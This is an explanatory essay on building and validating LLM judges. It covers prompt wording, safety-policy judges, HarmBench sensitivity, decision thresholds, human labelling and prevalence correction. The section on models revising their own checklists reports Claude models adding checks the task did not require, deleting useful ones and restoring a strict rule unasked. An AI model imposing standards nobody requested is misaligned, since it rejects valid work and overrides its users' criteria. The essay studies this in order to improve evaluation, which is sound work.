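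Another weakness is that the correct labels came partly from the judges. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct. They resolved only the remaining 47 answers by hand. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 answers, so the study could not detect any mistakes they shared on those. On another 124, any verdict that differed from that of the large majority was counted as an error. If a strict prompt rightly rejected an answer the majority had accepted, its verdict would have been counted as a false negative.

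Changing the model shifted the error mix by 23.2 points on average, compared with 18.1 points for changing the prompt. Almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false positives, possibly because another Gemini model had written the answers. Reasoning effort made no significant difference.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts. That is reasonable when the judge has a verified solution, since the solution already determines most verdicts. But a short question about humility leaves the judge to decide what counts as humble. In a separate test where judges rated the toxicity of sentences, longer prompts improved agreement with people (alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941), mainly because they clarified a confusing scale from −3 to 3.

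### Intended and accidental changes

When a researcher edits a classifier's prompt, the verdicts should change if the standard has changed and stay the same otherwise. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements on judges that decide whether an AI agent's actions complied with a safety policy.

For the intended change, they wrote a strict and a lenient policy that covered the same risks. The strict policy included "must not" and "any violation", and the lenient one included "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". For the accidental change, they rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving exceptions from the middle to a section at the start. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and threshold.

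The table shows how many verdicts changed. The last column gives the rate of random changes when the prompt stayed the same, which is already subtracted from the middle column.

| Judge | Strict to lenient | Moved exceptions, beyond random changes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
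| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

Switching to the lenient policy changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from unsafe to safe. The judges therefore responded to the policy's standard.

Whether the models changed the right number of verdicts is less clear. The records came from a collection with separate human labels under a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues drew a sample from it in which the two labels differed for half the records. If the 200 records in this test had the same balance, and the two policies matched the annotators' standards, about half the verdicts should have changed. In that case, DeepSeek changed too many and Claude Haiku too few.

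In the table, switching policies changed at least five times as many verdicts as moving the exceptions, which doesn't alter a policy's meaning. For large edits, this contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about equally to meaningful and meaningless edits. Their conclusion fits small edits better. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" throughout a policy, with nothing else changed, affected only 4.9% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 6.1% of Gemini's beyond random changes, slightly less than moving the exceptions did. A researcher who adjusts one phrase therefore can't assume that its meaning caused any change in the results.

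Accidental changes in a verdict are sometimes improvements. In one record, an agent had refused a clearly illegal request. The judge labeled the refusal unsafe every time until the exceptions were placed at the start of the policy, and then labeled it safe. The new verdict seems right, but none of the exceptions applied, so their position shouldn't have affected it.

Even text unrelated to the standard can change a classifier's verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about a review committee, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly towards unsafe. The 10.5% was for GPT-5.4 mini, which also changed 6.8% of its verdicts at random, so the added text may explain only part of that figure.

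GPT-5.6 Sol, the only leading model in the test, showed no extra changes after equivalent rewrites but still responded strongly to the lenient policy. A researcher would want this behavior from a judge, but the result comes from only one model. Results for one policy also may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4 mini was the most stable of the four smaller judges under the main policy and the least stable under a second one.

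### Rewordings on a safety benchmark

Accidental changes can be large enough to alter a published result. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests that developers use to measure how often a model complies. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 prompts. All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. They differed in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately and whether they gave it an expert role, and Zhang wrote three wordings of each combination.

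DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts, a spread of 24.2 points. Most of that spread came from rewording, since the rate varied by up to 20.1 points among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role. One wording gave the highest rate for DeepSeek under all four combinations of structure and role. When it assigned a role, it called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another wording used "senior AI safety evaluator". It isn't obvious why the first description should lead to so much stricter judgments.

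The shared definition of harm may have allowed these differences. Rates for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. A paraphrase of a copyrighted book isn't clearly "actionable information", so the definition didn't settle whether the judge should count it. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a 39.6-point change in their rate can move the overall rate by about 10 points. Adding a sentence about copyright to the definition might therefore have stabilised the results more than any choice of role.

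The rewordings rarely changed the order of models whose harmful rates were far apart. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt. But GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rates were close, often switched order.

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt gave the right rate, or whether the stricter versions caught more real harm or just raised more false alarms. Weng and colleagues had independent annotators check that their versions were equivalent, but Zhang did not, so some of the variation may come from real differences in meaning.

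### Asking for more evidence

A prompt can also state directly how much evidence a verdict needs. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two judges conservative, neutral and permissive decision rules for the same responses and criteria. They measured how often a verdict stayed the same under all three rules and treated greater stability as better.

A clear case should get the same verdict under any reasonable rule. But a judge that ignored the rules would also get a perfect score for consistency, so a researcher who wants to adjust a threshold by rewording the rule should also check that verdicts on borderline cases move in the intended direction.

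The study also found that the output format affected strictness. Judges that gave a verdict before explaining it had a higher true positive rate and a lower true negative rate than judges that explained first, so asking for the explanation first seems to make judges stricter. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also had a higher true positive rate and a lower true negative rate when it answered all the criteria in one request instead of separately. Zhang and colleagues took their correct labels from a majority vote of three larger models, so these rates measure agreement with those models rather than with people.

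A stronger requirement is to make the judge cite its evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on judges that look for errors in text based on a source. They numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for every error it reported. The average number of false positives fell 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88.

Such a rule suits contradictions, because the judge can cite the source sentence that the answer contradicts. But if the answer invents a detail that the source never mentions, there may be no sentence to cite, and a judge that follows the rule strictly could miss a real error. The rule would need an exception for claims without any support. The judge can also cite a sentence that doesn't support its complaint, which may be one reason most of the false positives remained.

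Giving the judge more information had larger effects in the same study. Stating the requirements for the text reduced false positives by 3.59 per error-free answer. For three judges, seeing the source raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive and true negative rates) from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795.

An example from Kumar and colleagues shows why a judge needs to see the sources. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it found that one of them listed a price per square foot. Without the sources, telling the judge to be stricter or more certain could not have revealed the contradiction.

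The humility researcher can adopt the citation rule by asking the classifier to quote the words that name a possible flaw before it answers yes. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the reply. This would catch invented evidence, and it should help with replies that only sound modest. It wouldn't settle whether "soil conditions vary" is specific enough.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

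How strict a classifier should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose that a miss costs M, a false find costs W and correct labels cost nothing. With a base rate of θ, the average cost per text is

Mθ(1 − H) + W(1 − θ)F

where H is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, as before. Under the standard signal detection model, the threshold with the lowest cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(W/M) × (1 − θ)/θ]

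The best threshold rises when false finds become more harmful or the property becomes rarer. The table shows the formula's results for the original humility classifier, using its d′ of 2.59 and a base rate of 5%.

| Cost of the errors | Best c | Humble replies found, of 50 | False finds, of 950 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 10 times as much as a false find | 0.25 | 43 | 58 | 42% |
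| Both cost the same | 1.14 | 28 | 7 | 80% |
| A false find costs 5 times as much as a miss | 1.76 | 16 | 1 | 94% |

The first row might suit a researcher who will read every positive result and can discard false finds quickly. The last row might suit one who needs a few clear examples for training material. The broad question's actual threshold of −0.45 would be best only if a miss were about 62 times as bad as a false find. Anyone who uses the broad question accepts that ratio, though few researchers would choose it deliberately.

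Better discrimination eases the trade-off. If a clearer definition raised d′ to 3.50 and the two errors were equally bad, the classifier would find 41 humble replies at the best threshold, with about 5 false finds. The original classifier could find 41 only by accepting many more false finds, so it makes sense to improve the definition before adjusting how strictly the classifier applies it.

No phrase reliably produces a particular value of c. In Laubrock's experiment, the shifts varied widely between models and even between two versions of the same sentence. The researcher can write a few versions, such as "any sign", "clear evidence" and "only if you can quote it", and calculate the average cost of each from its measured H and F. If the model's probabilities are available, it is simpler to keep one wording and change the probability needed for a yes. That moves the threshold without the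 risk of changing how the classifier interprets humility.

A researcher comparing two chatbots instead needs the largest possible H − F, to preserve the difference between them. Under the same model, H − F is largest when c is zero. For the humility classifier, it would then be 0.81, compared with 0.76 at the original threshold. This neutral threshold would still give 93 false finds, so the researcher might use one wording to compare chatbots and a stricter one to pick out examples.

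## Testing and revising criteria against human labels

Choosing a threshold by cost requires the classifier's true and false positive rates, H and F. The researcher can measure them only by comparing the classifier's answers with labels from people, which also show where the criterion is unclear. For the humility question, the work might go as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real replies, and collect some near misses separately, such as confident replies that end with a disclaimer.
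2. Have at least two people label every reply without seeing each other's labels or the classifier's.
3. Split the replies into a development set and a test set, with all replies to the same question in the same set, and put the test set away.
4. Write the criterion, run the classifier on the development set, and read every reply on which the people disagree with the classifier or with each other.
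5. Revise the criterion and run it again, until further changes stop helping.
6. Freeze the wording, the worked examples, the answer format and the version of the model.
7. Run the classifier on the test set and report both rates, each with an interval.

Near misses help in step 4 because they show which condition the classifier overlooks, but they would distort the rates in step 7. Suppose the classifier accepts 20% of the non-humble replies in a random sample and 60% of the near misses. If half of the non-humble replies in the test set were near misses, the measured false positive rate would be 40%, twice the rate in ordinary use.

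A useless criterion can also look good on a test set made up mostly of flawed examples. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, one set of generated checks passed 5.6% of correct security reports and rejected 98.6% of flawed ones. The checks would be 89% accurate on a test set with 90% flawed reports, but only 52% accurate on a balanced one. Reporting the two rates separately makes it obvious that the checks reject almost every report, whether correct or flawed.

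The same checks improved after a few labels were used as in steps 4 and 5. The researchers gave Claude Opus 36 reports, each with a human-style label of pass or fail and the judge's answer to each check. One correct report had failed three checks, including one that required a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Opus learned from such cases that recommendations were optional. After one revision, 81–83% of correct reports passed, and the checks still caught every flawed report they had caught before. For the eight systems whose labels Opus hadn't seen, 75% of correct reports passed, which is a better estimate of how the checks would do on new reports.

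### How many labels are enough

Suppose the test set contains 50 humble replies and the classifier finds 45, a true positive rate of 90%. A different 50 would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 50) ≈ 0.042

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 8 points. This approximation is rough for rates near 0% or 100%. An exact method gives an interval from 78% to 97%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many humble replies.

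Comparing two wordings of a criterion takes fewer labels if the classifier runs both on the same replies, because only the replies whose answers change affect the comparison. If a new wording corrects nine answers and spoils one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time, whereas a split of six to four could easily happen by chance.

Finding 50 humble replies at random takes about 1,000 labels. Labeling only the replies that the classifier accepted would take fewer, because humble replies are more common among them, but it measures the classifier's precision and doesn't measure how many humble replies it missed. To estimate both, the researcher could label all 238 accepted replies and a random 100 of the 762 rejected ones, then count each of those 100 as 7.62 replies. But only two of the rejected replies are humble in the invented data, so the sample would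 probably contain neither, and the true positive rate would appear to be 100%. If the sample contained one, the estimate would drop to 86%.

### Clarifying a criterion without labels

Models' answers are much cheaper to collect than human labels. A researcher might therefore clarify the clauses that several models interpret differently and take the models' increased agreement as a sign of success. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea with five models from three companies.

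Han and Kim divided each rubric into small criteria and had the models apply them to a development set. They then selected the criteria on which the models disagreed most, up to half of the criteria for each quality. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each one after seeing the disputed texts and the models' reasons, and Han and Kim attached examples that the models had unanimously passed and examples they had unanimously failed. As a control, they had Opus rewrite an equal number of unselected criteria. They used human labels only to evaluate the results.

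| Texts | Change in agreement between models (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chatbot dialogues (USR) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

(The last column uses a different measure for each collection, so its rows aren't comparable with each other.)

Only the rise in agreement between models on the news summaries met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. Rewriting the control criteria there produced almost no rise, so choosing the disputed criteria mattered. But the models came no closer to the expert ratings, although the interval for that change (−0.037 to 0.021) includes a small improvement. On all three collections, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed criteria than after rewriting the control ones, but each difference could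 be due to chance.

For example, under the humility criterion, some models might count "I can't tell from this description" as humble while others don't. An editor who sees only the models' answers could write a rule either way, and all the models might then follow it. If the editor chooses "no" where human labelers would say "yes", the models will agree more often but also be wrong more often. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement between models to find the unclear clause and a few human labels to decide how to clarify it.

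The experiment included only one round of editing, and the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models. On the medical conversations, the edits affected only 15% of the cases, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect there.

### Rules that raters follow but nobody wrote down

Models can also agree with one another because they all apply a criterion literally, while the human raters followed a rule that the criterion doesn't state. Rao and Callison-Burch looked for such rules when they compared model and human ratings. Most of the model judges rated texts lower than people did, and on all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

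One of the judges was Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 84 most confident errors with the verdicts of three language models on the same cases. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been unrelated to Jev's, about 50% would have matched. A second model is therefore a poor check on the first, even when it works differently and comes from another company.

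"Wrong" here means different from the average human rating. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. Disagreement can't explain the errors on texts where the raters were unanimous, so Rao and Callison-Burch read those errors and tried to infer how the raters had judged the texts.

| What the criterion says | What the raters seem to have done |
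|---|---|
| An essay with "some errors in grammar and usage" gets 3 out of 5, and 5 means "native-like facility" | Judged the errors against those of other learners in grades 8 to 12 |
| A chatbot's reply uses the fact it was given well | Said yes in all 18 cases where the chatbot had been given no fact (Jev said no in 16) |
| A reply is understandable, whatever its other faults | Tended to say no if the reply contradicted itself |
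| A chatbot discusses topics in depth | Expected only as much depth as a chatbot conversation can offer |

The best evidence comes from a criterion about how interesting a reply is, worded the same for two collections of dialogues. The judges were 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters on one collection and no more than 0.31 below on the other. Raising all the judges' ratings by one level would have increased exact agreement on the first collection from at most 27% to at least 69%, but reduced it on the second. So the judges weren't harsher than people by a fixed amount. Perhaps the raters compared each reply with others in its collection, which a judge that sees one reply at a time can't do. But the collections also differ in other ways. For example, one has replies based on supplied facts, and the criterion mentions interesting facts.

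Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory, and they didn't test whether adding the missing rules would bring the judges closer to people. A result from Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, counts against it. Given the same essay criteria, Decider matched the human label exactly in 51.0% of cases, about as often as one human rater matched another (51.4%). The missing rule evidently wasn't necessary for Decider to reach this level of agreement, and nobody has explained why.

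The humility researcher can look for unwritten rules by asking someone who didn't help write the criterion to apply it. If this person's labels differ from the original ones in a consistent way, the original labellers were probably using a rule that the criterion doesn't state. For example, they may have been ignoring disclaimers that the chatbot adds to every reply. The researcher can then add that rule to the criterion or decide that it was a mistake.

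### When a model revises its own checklist

Another shortcut is to have a model review the criterion for ambiguities and gaps, but this can make a working checklist reject correct reports. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, the researchers had Claude Opus review and revise the hand-written checks from their experiment on strictness four times. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, and to 11% when they repeated the process. Revisions by Haiku also lowered it to 6%, and revisions by Sonnet lowered it to 64%. The models had mainly added checks for advice on how to fix each weakness, which the task didn't require.

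The checklist based on 36 labelled reports had the opposite problem. Its open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system had caught every report that overlooked a weakness the checklist's author hadn't anticipated. Opus deleted this question from nearly every checklist, calling it vague. Sonnet replaced it with a closed list of expected weaknesses, and Haiku wrote the expected answer into several versions. The share of these omissions that the checklist caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25% with Opus, 25% with Sonnet and 67% with Haiku.

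Across 12 such series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each caught a flawed report that every other check missed, and only two had contributed to rejecting a correct report. The models therefore removed useful checks and left harmful ones in place.

Having the model write its own test cases didn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, Opus wrote 72 test reports, decided which should pass, and revised the checklist whenever the judge's verdict differed. The verdicts matched Opus's decisions on 71 or 72 reports in every round, but the checklist rejected 94% of the correct reports in the real set. Opus had put advice in the test reports it meant to pass, so the tests and the checklist contained the same mistake.

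Self-review had a similar effect on human-labelled texts. For RAGTruth, the collection of answers and summaries based on supplied texts, a checklist revised using labels ignored small errors in peripheral details. It passed 71% of the faithful texts held out from the revision, up from 43%. In one round of self-review, the model restored the strict rule without being asked to, on the grounds that a wrong date in a minor detail is still unfaithful, and the share fell to 46%. Some users would want the strict rule, but the annotators hadn't applied it.

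### Checking each revision against the labels

The researchers then treated revisions like changes to software, accepting them only after tests, which they called gates. Some gates depend on how well each check had performed on labelled reports.

If three checks reject the same flawed report, each gets a third of the credit for catching it. This credit is the check's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what each member contributes to a group. If the checks are added one at a time in random order, the report is rejected once the first of the three is added, and each is equally likely to be first. A check that alone rejects a flawed report gets full credit, and deleting it would let that report pass. The researchers divided the blame for rejecting correct reports in the same way.

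The table shows how four gates worked when models revised the security checklists. The last column describes the damage each gate failed to prevent. That damage was measured either on systems whose labels the gate hadn't used to judge the revision as a whole, or with the label of the report being scored held out.

| Gate | What it allows | Damage that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | A whole revision, if results on a labelled set barely fall | One revision changed nothing on the labelled set but cut correct reports passed elsewhere from 96% to 71% |
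| Freeze | New checks that don't reject most reports, but no changes to checks that came from people or labels | Some new checks rejected a minority of correct reports |
| Check records | Deletions that lose no unique catch, and additions that reject no correct report | It let models delete the open question about other weaknesses |
| Freeze and check records | Only changes that pass both | One rewritten check entered as if it were new and rejected correct reports |

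The checks' records couldn't justify keeping the open question, because each system had only one labelled report with an unanticipated omission. When the researchers held out that report's label for testing, none of the remaining labels could show that the question was useful. A check for a rare flaw can be essential even if no record shows its usefulness, so the freeze has to protect it.

The combined gate kept nine of ten series of revisions within five points of where they started. On RAGTruth, it held the share of faithful texts passed at 71%, compared with 48% after two ungated rounds. It worked less well on the SummEdits conversation summaries, where the share started at 78% and fell to 59% without a gate and 69% with one. Much of what had been learned from the labels on those summaries was in clauses inside longer checks, and freezing whole checks only partly protected those clauses.

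Letting a model only delete or merge checks was safer than letting it add them. These restricted revisions did not harm the security checklists, but they lowered performance by eight points on SummEdits, where merging produced longer, more demanding checks. Every judge and reviser in these experiments was a Claude model. Other models might drift towards different standards, but without labels there would still be nothing to prevent the drift.

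### When people change their minds or disagree

Human labels can be inconsistent because people often discover what they mean by a property while they are labelling. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* traces this observation to EvalGen (2024), a system that matches automatic checks to human grades, whose developers called the effect criteria drift. Someone labelling replies for humility may start by rejecting every reply without a specific doubt, then decide after 200 replies that a frank retraction is humble too. The early labels then follow a different standard from the later ones. The researcher should have people relabel the early replies once their standard has settled, but before looking at the classifier's results on the test set. Otherwise it would be easy to change only the labels that make the classifier look wrong.

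Two careful people can also disagree about a reply when both have made up their minds. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared their own labels with those of 13 models on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. For each text, they compared the models with one of the three people and noted whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies where people were more consistent, the models matched that person on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they didn't. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that people disagreed about.

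Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a difference between a model and a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. That is fair for texts with two defensible readings. However, the three coders had no prior training or discussion, and in half of the studies their agreement was low (an average alpha of 0.28). Trained coders would probably have set a higher standard for the models to match. Disagreement among models can help to identify ambiguous texts, but the other models shared some of Jev's errors, so agreement among them doesn't show that a text is clear.

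A better criterion can resolve some of these disputes. For one of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came to agree with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other. The same people had already labelled these texts once, so familiarity may explain part of the rise. The two weakest models did worse with the longer instructions.

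Some texts will remain ambiguous whatever the criterion says. Labeling them all "no" would be consistent, but it would bias the count. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 replies are clearly humble and another 25 could go either way. The share of humble replies is then between 4.0% and 6.5%, depending on how many of the 25 are counted as humble. To avoid reading the whole set, the researcher can use disagreement between models to estimate which replies are ambiguous, then check a random sample by hand and adjust the estimate. If many replies are ambiguous, the range will be too wide to be useful, which suggests that the criterion needs more work.

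The test results should also show the disputed replies separately, because leaving them out makes the classifier look better than it will be in use, and treating one person's view of them as the truth makes it look worse than it is.

### False alarms about rare failures

Most of the replies the humility classifier flagged were false alarms, and the problem is worse for rarer properties. If one reply in 1,000 has a serious fault and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about ten false alarms for each real fault.

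*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and schoolchildren. The company uses 21 classifiers to look for failures such as unsafe advice, excessive praise or truncated answers, and analysts review the flags. Over six months, the classifiers made 2.5 million judgements and flagged 140,000 failures. A second model disagreed with 94% of those flags.

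That figure alone doesn't prove the flags were wrong, because the second model could have been mistaken. So Rohlfs and colleagues checked the flags on 2,482 invented test cases, using fixed rules for the common types of error and human review for the rest. Of 4,002 flags, only 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. Since 21 classifiers judged every case, the false positive rate was only about 7.6%. That would look acceptable for a common property, but these failures were so rare that analysts got 166 false alarms for each real one.

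To revise the classifiers, they chose a model for each one. For most classifiers, the model judged each case up to five times, and the classifier raised an alarm only if every run found a failure. They also rewrote most of the criteria to require clear or pervasive failures. For example, the old criterion for excessive praise counted three or more phrases of praise in a short span as a failure, so it flagged warm replies that also gave specific corrections. The new one treats the count as supporting evidence and requires the excess to be unambiguous and to dominate the reply.

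After the changes, the classifiers raised 88 alarms on the same cases, of which 43 were correct (49% precision). False alarms fell by 99%. To check that the classifiers still found failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 cases with severe, unmistakable faults, and the revised classifiers caught all of them.

A perfect score on a small test set leaves a classifier's true detection rate uncertain. Some classifiers had only 12 severe cases, and one that catches all 12 could have a true rate as low as 73.5%, the lower end of an exact 95% interval. With 79 out of 79, the lower end is 95.4%. The test also covers only severe failures. Requiring five runs to agree could miss many milder ones, since five independent runs that each flag a failure 95% of the time would all flag it only 77% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same errors, so the actual loss is probably smaller,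 but nobody measured it.

The improvement in precision is likely to be smaller on new data, too. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the same 2,482 cases they used to report results, and reviewed the later flags entirely by hand. They also changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much the new wording contributed.

The model's version is one of the things to freeze, because an upgrade can change the results even if the criterion stays the same. When a vendor upgraded one of a company's judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the company's product hadn't suddenly become less accurate. A new model therefore needs a new test against the human labels.

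### Correcting a measured share

A researcher who wants only a total can keep an imperfect classifier and correct its count. Write p for the share of texts it labels as having the property, q₁ for its true positive rate (H in the earlier formulas) and q₀ for its true negative rate (1 − F). The earlier formula for the expected share of yes answers then becomes

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ, the true share, gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + 1 − q₀, and therefore

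θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the humility classifier, this is (0.238 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.038 / 0.76, or 5%, which is the true share. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to language model judges.

The labelled set can have a different base rate from the real replies, because the formula uses only q₁ and q₀. A correction based on precision needs the base rates to match. Suppose half of the labelled replies are humble. Then 83% of the labelled replies that the classifier marked yes would be humble, as would 5% of those it marked no. Applying those shares to the 1,000 real replies would give an estimate of 23% humble, which is almost as wrong as the original count.

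The exact result of 5% assumes that the researcher knows both rates exactly. If they come from m₁ humble and m₀ other labelled replies, and p comes from n replies, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 replies and 50 labelled replies of each kind, the 95% interval is 5% plus or minus 14 points. The share can't be negative, so the researcher could say only that it lies between 0% and 19%. Most of the uncertainty comes from q₀, because nearly all the replies are non-humble. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the researcher would label about seven non-humble replies for each humble one, which would reduce the margin to 11 points.

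Labelling 100 random replies and counting the humble ones would give a smaller margin of error, about 4 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected classifier is more precise than this direct count for the same number of labels. If the classifier's two rates are equal and it can judge an unlimited number of texts, both rates must be above about 85% even when half the texts have the property, and above about 96% when only 5% do. None of the seven judges they compared on users' preferences between chatbots met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

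Correction is more attractive when the researcher can use the same labels many times, for example to compare twenty chatbots. But this works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Suppose a new chatbot adds a modest disclaimer to many confident replies, so that the classifier wrongly accepts 40% of the chatbot's non-humble replies instead of 20%. If the true share of humble replies is 5%, the classifier will label 42.8% as humble, and the formula with the old error rates will give a corrected estimate of 30%.

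The formula also fails when q₀ + q₁ is 1 or less, since the classifier is then no better than guessing. When the sum is slightly above 1, the formula magnifies small errors. With rates of 60% and 55%, the denominator is 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in p becomes an error of nearly seven points in the estimate. If p is below 1 − q₀, the estimate is negative. This can happen by chance when the property is rare, but a large negative value suggests that the rates don't apply to the new texts.

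If the errors depend on something measurable, such as how long the reply is or whether it includes a disclaimer, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the replies by that feature, estimating the error rates for each group, correcting each group's count, and averaging the results weighted by group size. Each group then needs enough human labels, including some for replies from every chatbot whose style the original labels didn't cover.
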